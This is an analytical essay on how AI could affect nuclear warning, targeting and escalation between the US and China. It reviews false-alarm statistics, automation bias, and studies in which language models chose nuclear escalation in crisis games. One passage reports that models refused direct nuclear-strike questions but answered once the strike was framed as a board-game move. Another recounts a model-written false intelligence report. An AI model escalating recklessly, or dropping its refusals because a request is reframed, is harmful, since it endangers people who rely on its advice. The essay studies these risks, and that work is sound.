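Corruption is another reason for caution. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes malfunctioning silo lids. It also says that He Weidong, then one of China's most senior officers, complained in March 2024 about false reports to the military leadership. He Weidong later lost his post in a corruption purge. A leader who distrusts the officers passing on a warning has good reason to hesitate to act on it, though that distrust might also make software more attractive.

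Much of the public case that China is moving toward launch on warning comes from the Pentagon, and newspapers and think tanks that repeat its findings do not independently confirm them. Much of the Pentagon's data ends in late 2024 or early 2025, according to another War on the Rocks article. China has not acknowledged the posture. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that launch on warning would violate no first use, although the 2013 textbook contradicts this. China is probably building the option and rehearsing it, but outsiders do not know how many silos it would cover or how much proof of an attack Xi would demand.

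Richter and Tom suspect that China has no strict rule requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They cite China's emphasis on speed, a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI in which the main worry was missing a real attack, and a Rocket Force research director who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. This is weak evidence about a rule that China would keep secret, and Richter and Tom do not claim high confidence. China has both satellites and radars, so it could require both to confirm an attack.

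### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 shifts, and the chance of an attack during any shift is 1 in 100,000. In 10 million shifts there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. About 9 per cent of the alarms (99 out of 1,099) would be real.

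Bayes' rule gives the general answer. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *d* at 99 per cent, it gives these results:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
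| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would rise from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the alarm would still be as likely to be false as real. A crisis that raised *p*, the prior probability of an attack, to 1 in 1,000 would lift the chance to 91 per cent without any change in the sensors. Much of the leader's confidence in the alarm would then come from a guess about the enemy's intentions.

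The crisis could also raise *f*. If false alarms became ten times as common, the probability that an alarm was real would fall from 91 per cent back to 50. A leader who had bought the better software and still trusted its peacetime false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would put that probability at 99 per cent.

False alarms will probably be more common in a crisis. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the software on, and engineers have to test it mostly on quiet days. According to Hayes, operators at the main American satellite warning base see six to 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Fighting could also damage radars, and an enemy could try to deceive the sensors or corrupt the software's training data.

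People may also relax their own checks. Under the 2011 instruction, operators in the American regional warning system had to take two actions to send a missile report, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis. Regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. The same satellites serve both regional and nuclear warning, so a mistake in one could spread to the other. Hayes also cites a study showing that American officers held four times as many conferences to assess possible threats in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s. These figures count meetings, not false alarms, but they suggest how much busier a warning centre becomes when tension rises.

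AI could also weaken the protection that a second sensor provides. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm in one shift out of 100, for unrelated reasons, both will give one in the same shift only once in 10,000 shifts. If a single program combines their data and has a fault that produces a false alarm in one shift out of 1,000, false alarms become 11 times as common, and a peacetime alarm is less than 1 per cent likely to be real. Richter and Tom see this danger in Chinese research on combining sensors, although combining them also reduces random errors and keeps the system working if one fails. Running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would keep their alarms more independent.

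### Three Cold War false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

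On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American command posts display incoming missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers concluded that the warning was false because the number of missiles kept changing erratically and the sensors showed none, but the fault returned three days later.

The Soviet case depended more on one person. On 26 September 1983, satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted the new satellite system and thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, but a report of an attack would have gone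 to people who could.

AI might have caught the 1980 fault faster, because random numbers do not look like an attack. The 1979 data would have been harder to identify as false, because it came from an exercise meant to look like an attack. In 1983, software trained on enough examples of reflected sunlight might have filtered out the signal, but Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, came from outside the sensor data. All three alarms also happened when the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting, so an attack seemed unlikely to begin with. The same doubts would be harder to defend after several days of bombing.

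### Automation bias and the human who approves

Psychologists have tested how readily people stop doubting a machine that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and some had a computer that pointed out problems. When the computer missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they could see gauges they knew were accurate.

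Training does not remove the effect. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. All of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. The pilots' situation was closer to launch on warning than the student experiment was, because they had to act quickly on an alarm for a rare and dangerous event.

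More recent evidence shows that people do not always trust the machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew more. Nuclear warning crews are trained to expect false alarms and might do better than the pilots, but nobody has published a comparable experiment with them.

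Even a leader with no automation bias may have little choice but to rely on AI. The president would hear a summary rather than inspect satellite readings, and could check little of it in seven minutes. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped the summary, because the software might run outside NC3. This would not break the human-control pledge, because a person would still make the decision. In 1979 officers could check the sensors directly instead of relying on the faulty display. That check would be much less useful if the same software processed every sensor's data before anyone saw it.

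### The case for AI in warning

The existing warning system has its own risks, so refusing AI is not obviously the safer choice. Operators get tired, and the data has grown far beyond what a small team can read. Software could compare every new signal with thousands of past launches and false alarms without fatigue. Chinese experts cited by China Brief hope AI would separate real warnings from false ones and leave more time for a decision. In a 2018 report that Saalman cites, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders reliable information when they cannot guess each other's intentions.

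If AI saved two minutes on classification and assessment, it could double a two-minute deliberation. Hays thinks AI that makes warning data clearer could allow longer conferences with more people, which would give someone like Petrov a better chance to object. But a military could also use the two minutes to fire sooner, which is a real possibility given the Chinese emphasis on reaction speed.

Warning software is most useful when it helps people question an alarm, for example by recognising a known type of reflection or a broken component, and less useful when it produces a high-confidence assessment that nobody has time to examine. In either case, its error rate in wartime would remain an estimate.

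### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union found a different way to relieve the pressure on a leader facing an uncertain warning. Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. In the version they built, officers in a deep bunker could act if the leadership had activated the system in advance, there were signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and contact with the high command had been lost. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

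Perimeter's advantage for crisis stability was that a leader who knew retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning and could wait to see whether anything exploded. Its disadvantage was that a few officers, cut off from everyone else, would have had to decide whether the conditions for launch had really been met. Moscow also kept the system secret, so Washington could not take it into account.

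There is no public evidence that China has built anything similar. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China would automate retaliation, partly because Xi has affirmed the need for human control. They also cite a 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, whose author used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against such systems.

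## How a conventional war over Taiwan could turn nuclear

In a war over Taiwan, American conventional weapons could destroy parts of China's nuclear force while the United States was trying only to protect its ships and bases. China could then conclude that its nuclear force was under attack, even without a false missile warning. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, has done much of the work on how this could happen. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for conventional strikes on equipment that an enemy uses in both nuclear and conventional operations. The attacker wants to weaken the enemy's conventional forces, but also damages the enemy's ability to command its nuclear weapons.

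### Missiles, sensors and networks with two roles

The DF-26 missile is the clearest Chinese case of entanglement. At least one DF-26 brigade, based at Korla in the far west, appears to handle both nuclear and conventional warheads, according to Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky*, which cites a 2017 Chinese state television report.

American intelligence could mistake conventional DF-26s for nuclear ones. The opposite mistake, which Acton also raises in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, may be worse. China might disperse nuclear-armed launchers to protect them, and American forces might bomb them, believing they were conventional. Acton writes in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) that mistakes and doubts about whether unfired missiles are nuclear have been frequent throughout the nuclear age.

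Even a small bombing campaign would probably hit a nuclear unit. About a third of China's 300 shorter-range launchers have a nuclear role, so if American aircraft hit ten at random, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that at least one had that role. The Diplomat (2020) counts an attack on any DF-26 launcher as nuclear counterforce, because China could use any of them to retaliate. Losing ten launchers would leave China's intercontinental missiles intact, so Beijing's response would depend largely on whether it expects the strikes to continue.

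Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear missiles, but they now also help missile defences find conventional ones, as Acton explains in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. China would therefore have a reason to blind them before firing conventional missiles at Guam. The Washington Times' *Inside the Ring* reports an American intelligence assessment that China is developing lasers to attack military satellites. American leaders could see the loss of early-warning satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike.

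The United States could face the same temptation. China's satellites would probably be its best means of detecting hypersonic gliders, which are fast, manoeuvring weapons that are hard to detect with ground radars. Acton argues that if the United States used conventional gliders, it would have a new reason to attack those satellites. China's large warning radars matter less in a conventional war because they cannot detect most American conventional weapons. But the United States might still bomb the radars because they can track its satellites.

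Outsiders know less about China's command networks. Acton (2018) notes that some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so their command equipment may be in the same places. An attack meant to cut off a conventional brigade could then also cut off a nuclear one.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) identifies three ways such damage could lead to nuclear use. The first is crisis instability, since a country that is losing launchers and radars may fear losing the rest. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which a country mistakes a conventional attack on its sensors for the start of a nuclear one. The third is the "damage-limitation window", in which a country that needs its satellites and radars to destroy or intercept enemy nuclear missiles might act before it loses them. In the formula for crisis stability, a single bombing raid could lower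 *F* by destroying launchers and raise *p* if it is mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack.

### From a target list to a nuclear alert

A hypothetical strike takes place in the first week of a war. DF-26 launchers have left their garrison, and American commanders expect them to fire at Guam. A large radar nearby is tracking American satellites.

| What happens | Who could stop it | What that person would need to know |
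|---|---|---|
| Software combines satellite images and radio intercepts, identifies the launchers, and ranks them and the radar near the top of a target list | An intelligence analyst | Whether this brigade has a nuclear role, and whether warheads have left storage |
| Planners assign aircraft and conventional missiles to each target | A target planner | That the radar also warns China of nuclear attack |
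| A commander approves the strike | The commander | What else China has lost that day, and whether the strike could wait |
| Officers in Beijing lose the radar and cannot reach the brigade | The senior officer at the warning centre | That the weapons were conventional and most nuclear launchers are safe |
| The Central Military Commission orders crews to load nuclear warheads | Xi Jinping | What the Americans wanted to achieve, and whether they will stop |
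| American satellites detect the loading, and advisers urge an attack before the crews finish | The US president | That China is protecting its force and does not plan to fire first |

Everyone in this sequence could act reasonably on the information they had. The analyst is right that the vehicles are DF-26 launchers, and the commander has good reason to protect Guam. But they are missing facts about China's nuclear force and what Beijing will believe, and a program built to rank conventional threats would not supply those facts unless its designers had thought to include them. The commander is probably in the best position to stop the sequence, because once the bombs land, each government has to guess at the other's intentions. Experts on AI and nuclear weapons told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that decisions about nuclear and conventional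 targets are getting harder to separate.

A recent case shows how false information can get past the people who are supposed to check it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the report indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, which was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that the military had begun planning to intercept the vessel. Their account for CNN rests on unnamed sources, and the ship was a long way from Taiwan. Still, people treated a model's output as intelligence and started planning a military operation around it, even though no autonomous weapon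 was involved.

### Faster strike cycles

Militaries want AI in targeting largely because it shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. Suppose ten reviewers each work 12 hours a day. With 240 proposed targets a day, they can spend half an hour on each, but with 1,000 they have about seven minutes. Seven minutes may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but probably not to find out which brigade it belongs to or how Beijing would view its loss. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information as well as speed up escalation. Automation bias would make a hurried reviewer even less likely to object.

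China is also getting faster. The Chinese company MizarVision claims it can track American medium-range missiles around the Asia-Pacific "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Keating (2026), in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, relays a hypothetical from nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. A battle-management program then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China loses most of the time it would have had to judge whether the attack was nuclear. The United States has no conventional intercontinental missile today, so the details are speculative. But a program designed to hit targets quickly would not count the enemy's lost decision time as a drawback unless someone had programmed it to.

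Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares the danger of automated systems escalating a conflict to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped send the Dow Jones index down nearly 9 per cent within minutes. The comparison works better for cyber operations and air defence, where software can respond in seconds, than for a whole war. Ships and missile launchers still take hours to move, so people have time to intervene.

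Speed could also cause escalation without any misunderstanding. Acton told Keating that if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. This fits the results of 15 wargames described in *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024), in which the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule.

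### Autonomous vehicles and the Hoover wargame

Autonomous vehicles make an opponent's intentions harder to judge. If an American submarine follows a Chinese missile submarine, Beijing can assume that the American captain is following orders. An underwater drone in the same place might have been sent to follow the Chinese submarine, but it might also be malfunctioning or running a search pattern that happened to cross the submarine's path. The Washington Times reported that a US Navy survey ship had sailed through the Taiwan Strait gathering data for future underwater drone operations.

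The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a wargame between August 2023 and November 2024 to study what people do after an autonomous system kills someone by mistake (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). In the players' briefing, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (Hoover Institution, 2023), Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near Taiwan. The group's commander asks to switch on an AI system that links the ships' defences and chooses targets. The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. Letting it fire without human approval would make it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The players, acting as senior officials, advise the president on whether and how to use it.

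*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a war game played by 214 experts in 48 teams. In the second half of the game, the president has used a weapon system regardless of the players' advice, and it has misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Telling teams that the system was more accurate, or its crew better trained, made no detectable difference to their choices, though with only about a dozen teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the game could have missed a modest effect. China's behaviour after the misfire did affect their choices. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the misfire did so again afterwards 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had begun by de-escalating.

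Keating played on the Chinese side in a war game in the autumn of 2025. The team switched on a system that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests and required human approval before firing. It still malfunctioned and hit an American vessel, killing people aboard. American politicians called for revenge, and the players heard that President Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan. All the groups kept requiring human approval before the system fired, however dangerous the crisis became.

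The organisers wrote the misfire into the script, so the game is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The options in the American version ranged from diplomacy to conventional strikes and invasion, so the published results also don't show whether leaders would go on to use nuclear weapons. They do suggest that choosing the settings carefully beforehand may matter less than how each government behaves after people have died. A government whose machine has killed someone will naturally say that it was an accident, and the other side has little reason to believe it.

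### Cyber intrusion and the outages of November 2026

Hackers who want to copy files and hackers who want to shut down a network start in much the same way, by getting in, exploring and securing a way back. A victim who discovers an intruder at that stage has to guess the purpose, and often the culprit. A British government report covered by The Washington Times describes Chinese hackers using networks of hijacked devices to hide both espionage and intrusions into infrastructure. If a network carries nuclear as well as conventional messages, a spy looking for information on fuel deliveries could appear to be preparing to block a launch order. AI helps attackers find and exploit more weaknesses, which makes it more likely that a victim will discover an intruder and face this uncertainty.

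Networks also fail without an intruder. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate faults disrupted Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose outage grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, lost an internal network it uses for classified communications. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA outage on security repairs. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some systems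 did not come back online after technicians patched them.

Suppose the NSA's network had failed on the third day of a war over Taiwan. Assume that the network has a 1 per cent chance of an innocent failure on any given day, and that a Chinese cyberattack would certainly bring it down. If the chance of such an attack on a peacetime day is 1 in 100,000, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent that an attack caused the failure. If officials in wartime put the daily chance of attack at 2 per cent, that probability rises to 67 per cent. Several failures in a week would look even more like a planned attack, although hurried repairs to many systems could easily cause them.

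Clayton explained the NSA outage on the day it happened. In a war, commanders might not wait that long for an explanation, or believe it. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems, a threat that Acton considers disproportionate. Officials also could not assume that every fault was accidental. Later in November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was responsible.

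### Reasons to expect restraint

Some analysts think the danger of entanglement is overstated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that countries have attacked dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that leaders may leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky, an effect it calls "deterrence through entanglement". That effect depends on the attacker knowing that a target may be nuclear, and the analyst and planner in the hypothetical strike did not know this. The precedents also offer limited reassurance, because no nuclear power has bombed another's missile bases for days on end.

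Leaders would have strong reasons to stop escalating even after losing a nuclear launcher. China would suffer far more from a nuclear war than from the loss of ten DF-26s, and it could still retaliate later with its intercontinental missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand the launch decision to machines, though it accepts that miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war. In Cancian's games, American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from using nuclear weapons, but faster strikes would leave less time for diplomacy.

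Governments can also accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This restraint may make drones more tempting targets, and it would not help in a case like the Hoover game, where the machine killed people.

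Better information could prevent some mistakes. Of the 300 Chinese launchers in the earlier example, 100 had a nuclear role. If software correctly identified 90 of these and commanders spared them, the chance that ten strikes would hit at least one nuclear launcher would fall from 98 per cent to 39. A program could also check each proposed target against a list of radars and command posts that serve nuclear forces, and refer doubtful cases to a senior officer. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate, while keeping people in charge of launch decisions.

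China has good reason to make its nuclear launchers hard to distinguish from conventional ones, because an enemy that cannot identify them would struggle to destroy them before China can use them. A list of nuclear launchers for American forces to avoid could also be used to target them, and Beijing could not be sure which use American commanders intended.

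## What simulated crises show about AI and people

Outsiders have never been able to observe a language model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated crises. Some have AI models play the leaders, others ask models to choose from a list of options, and a few ask people how they would react to a threat that a machine would carry out. Some of the results are alarming, but the highest rates of nuclear use come from tests whose rules reward it.

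### A nuclear crisis game between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assesses its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces what it will do and then chooses what it actually does, so the announcement can be a bluff. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options shown to them as descriptions without numbers. Eight are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven more run from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The top ten range from a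 hint that nuclear weapons are under consideration to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The side that picks the higher rung generally gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Nuclear-level moves carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raises them by up to three rungs. Only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it counts every choice at or above the escalation ladder's rung for a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, a category that includes signals.

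The three models sometimes reduced the violence, but in about 650 choices none of them ever picked a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option they chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six out of eight when the game had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It reached the limited-strike rung or higher in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it was behind on the last turn but won after using a tactical nuclear weapon, on the reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

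The rules explain much of this. After the last turn the opponent cannot retaliate, as a real country still could, so *F*, the expected loss from striking first, nearly disappears. The scenarios with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The lack of concessions is also less surprising because yielding means losing territory, and some prompts include warnings that backing down will bring further challenges.

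The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose all-out nuclear war. With only 21 games, some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Eight models and 151 nuclear decisions

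*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger test. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each cover arms control, intervention against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country making the decision and added sentences about the stakes to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. The questions have no correct answers, so the scores measure what a model tends to choose, not how good its advice is.

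In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

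Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM declined in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated slightly more often than not. Models refused partly because the question allowed only cooperation or non-cooperation. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, models chose it in 14 out of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

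The models' answers were more alike on the other two subjects. Most answers favoured a middle course in response to another state's nuclear programme, and at least 99 per cent of each model's answers advised against building nuclear weapons.

The same model often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt:

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
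| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asks a question only once would not see this variation. If a model has a one-in-five chance of recommending a nuclear option each time it answers a question, someone who asks that question five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). So an adviser who already favours a nuclear threat could probably find support for it by asking repeatedly. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

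The share of nuclear options also varied by country. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do rely more on early nuclear threats. Adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant increase.

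Two studies from 2024 shaped this research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns and saw sudden escalation that was hard to predict. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions in the four models tuned for public use, but about 7 per cent in an untuned version of GPT-4. Lamparth and colleagues had three models play the same Taiwan Strait game as their human experts, with no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models' choices barely changed when the prompt described the players as pacifists or sociopaths.

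Later work confirmed that models differ widely and that their answers are unstable. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar risks in 12 newer models, including some with better reasoning. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, but the United States had the lowest nuclear rate in the 2026 test. Both results can be true if models readily recommend American conventional force. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, so their results cannot show whether experts would have been more restrained than the newer models.

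### How much the test decides the answer

The same version of GPT-5.2 can look very cautious or very dangerous. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt left out civilians and morality. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time.

| Test | What could follow a nuclear strike | GPT-5.2's record |
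|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Nothing, because the question ended there | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Crisis game without a deadline | Retaliation on the next turn | Reached the limited-strike rung or higher in 17% of games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | No retaliation after the last turn | Reached that rung or higher in 100% of games |
| One-move game in English | Certain victory | Launched in 100% of runs |

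These percentages are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one in a single question. Still, they vary too widely for any one of them to represent GPT-5.2's general willingness to start a nuclear war. In the one-move game, a model that recommends a launch may just be following an instruction to win.

Small changes in wording can affect how often a model launches as much as the rules do. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another scenario, where its side was already winning and did not need to launch, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with the ordinary English prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised this to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent. Neither instruction mentioned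 nuclear weapons. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Touchent did not test Chinese, and the benchmark used only English, so neither study shows how the models would advise a Chinese officer working in Chinese. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but they all took part once the prompt presented the strike as a move in a board game. Those refusals might protect against careless use, but a user can get around them by rewording the question.

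### From playing a president to briefing one

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A military is more likely to use them to summarise intelligence, predict what an enemy will do or draft options. Even a model with no tendency to escalate can do harm in these jobs. None of these tests would have caught an error like the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, because the researchers gave the models the facts of each crisis and did not check whether the models could report those facts accurately.

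The forecasts in Payne's game come closest to intelligence work. The ladder assigns hidden scores from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. But each model underestimated the opponent's move by at least 200 points in between 6 and 11 per cent of its forecasts. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. The models were predicting other language models, however, so these results may be a poor guide to how well a model would predict Xi Jinping.

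The tested models also went out of date quickly. Payne's version of Claude dated from May 2025, nine months before the paper, and the other two 2026 studies each used a later version. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than any in these studies. A new generation can behave very differently. Rivera and colleagues, for example, found GPT-3.5 among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least. Armed forces would also add their own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues argue that each finished system needs its own evaluation. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of any system either military might use now. The models' sensitivity to wording and rules is a better reason for caution, since it has appeared across several generations.

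A test of real decision support would start with a file of intelligence whose truth the researchers know. It might contain reports on 20 missile launchers, some of them nuclear, along with one false report and one faulty sensor reading. Half the teams of officers would work with the AI system and half without it. Researchers could then measure:

- how often the system's summary contains a false statement or leaves out an important doubt
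- whether events that it calls 90 per cent likely turn out to be true about nine times in ten
- whether its answer changes when someone rewords the question, translates it or asks again
- whether officers with the system catch the planted errors more or less often than officers without it, and how long they take

The last measurement matters most because it would extend the automation bias experiments from pilots and students to the people who would brief a leader.

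Detecting rare errors takes far more trials. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in 30 Japanese runs of the scenario in which it was already winning, but a true launch rate of almost 10 per cent would still produce that result about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error happens less than once in 1,000 uses, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. They can run software that many times, but they cannot assemble 3,000 teams of officers. The result would also hold only for crises like the ones in the test.

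### Threats that a machine would carry out

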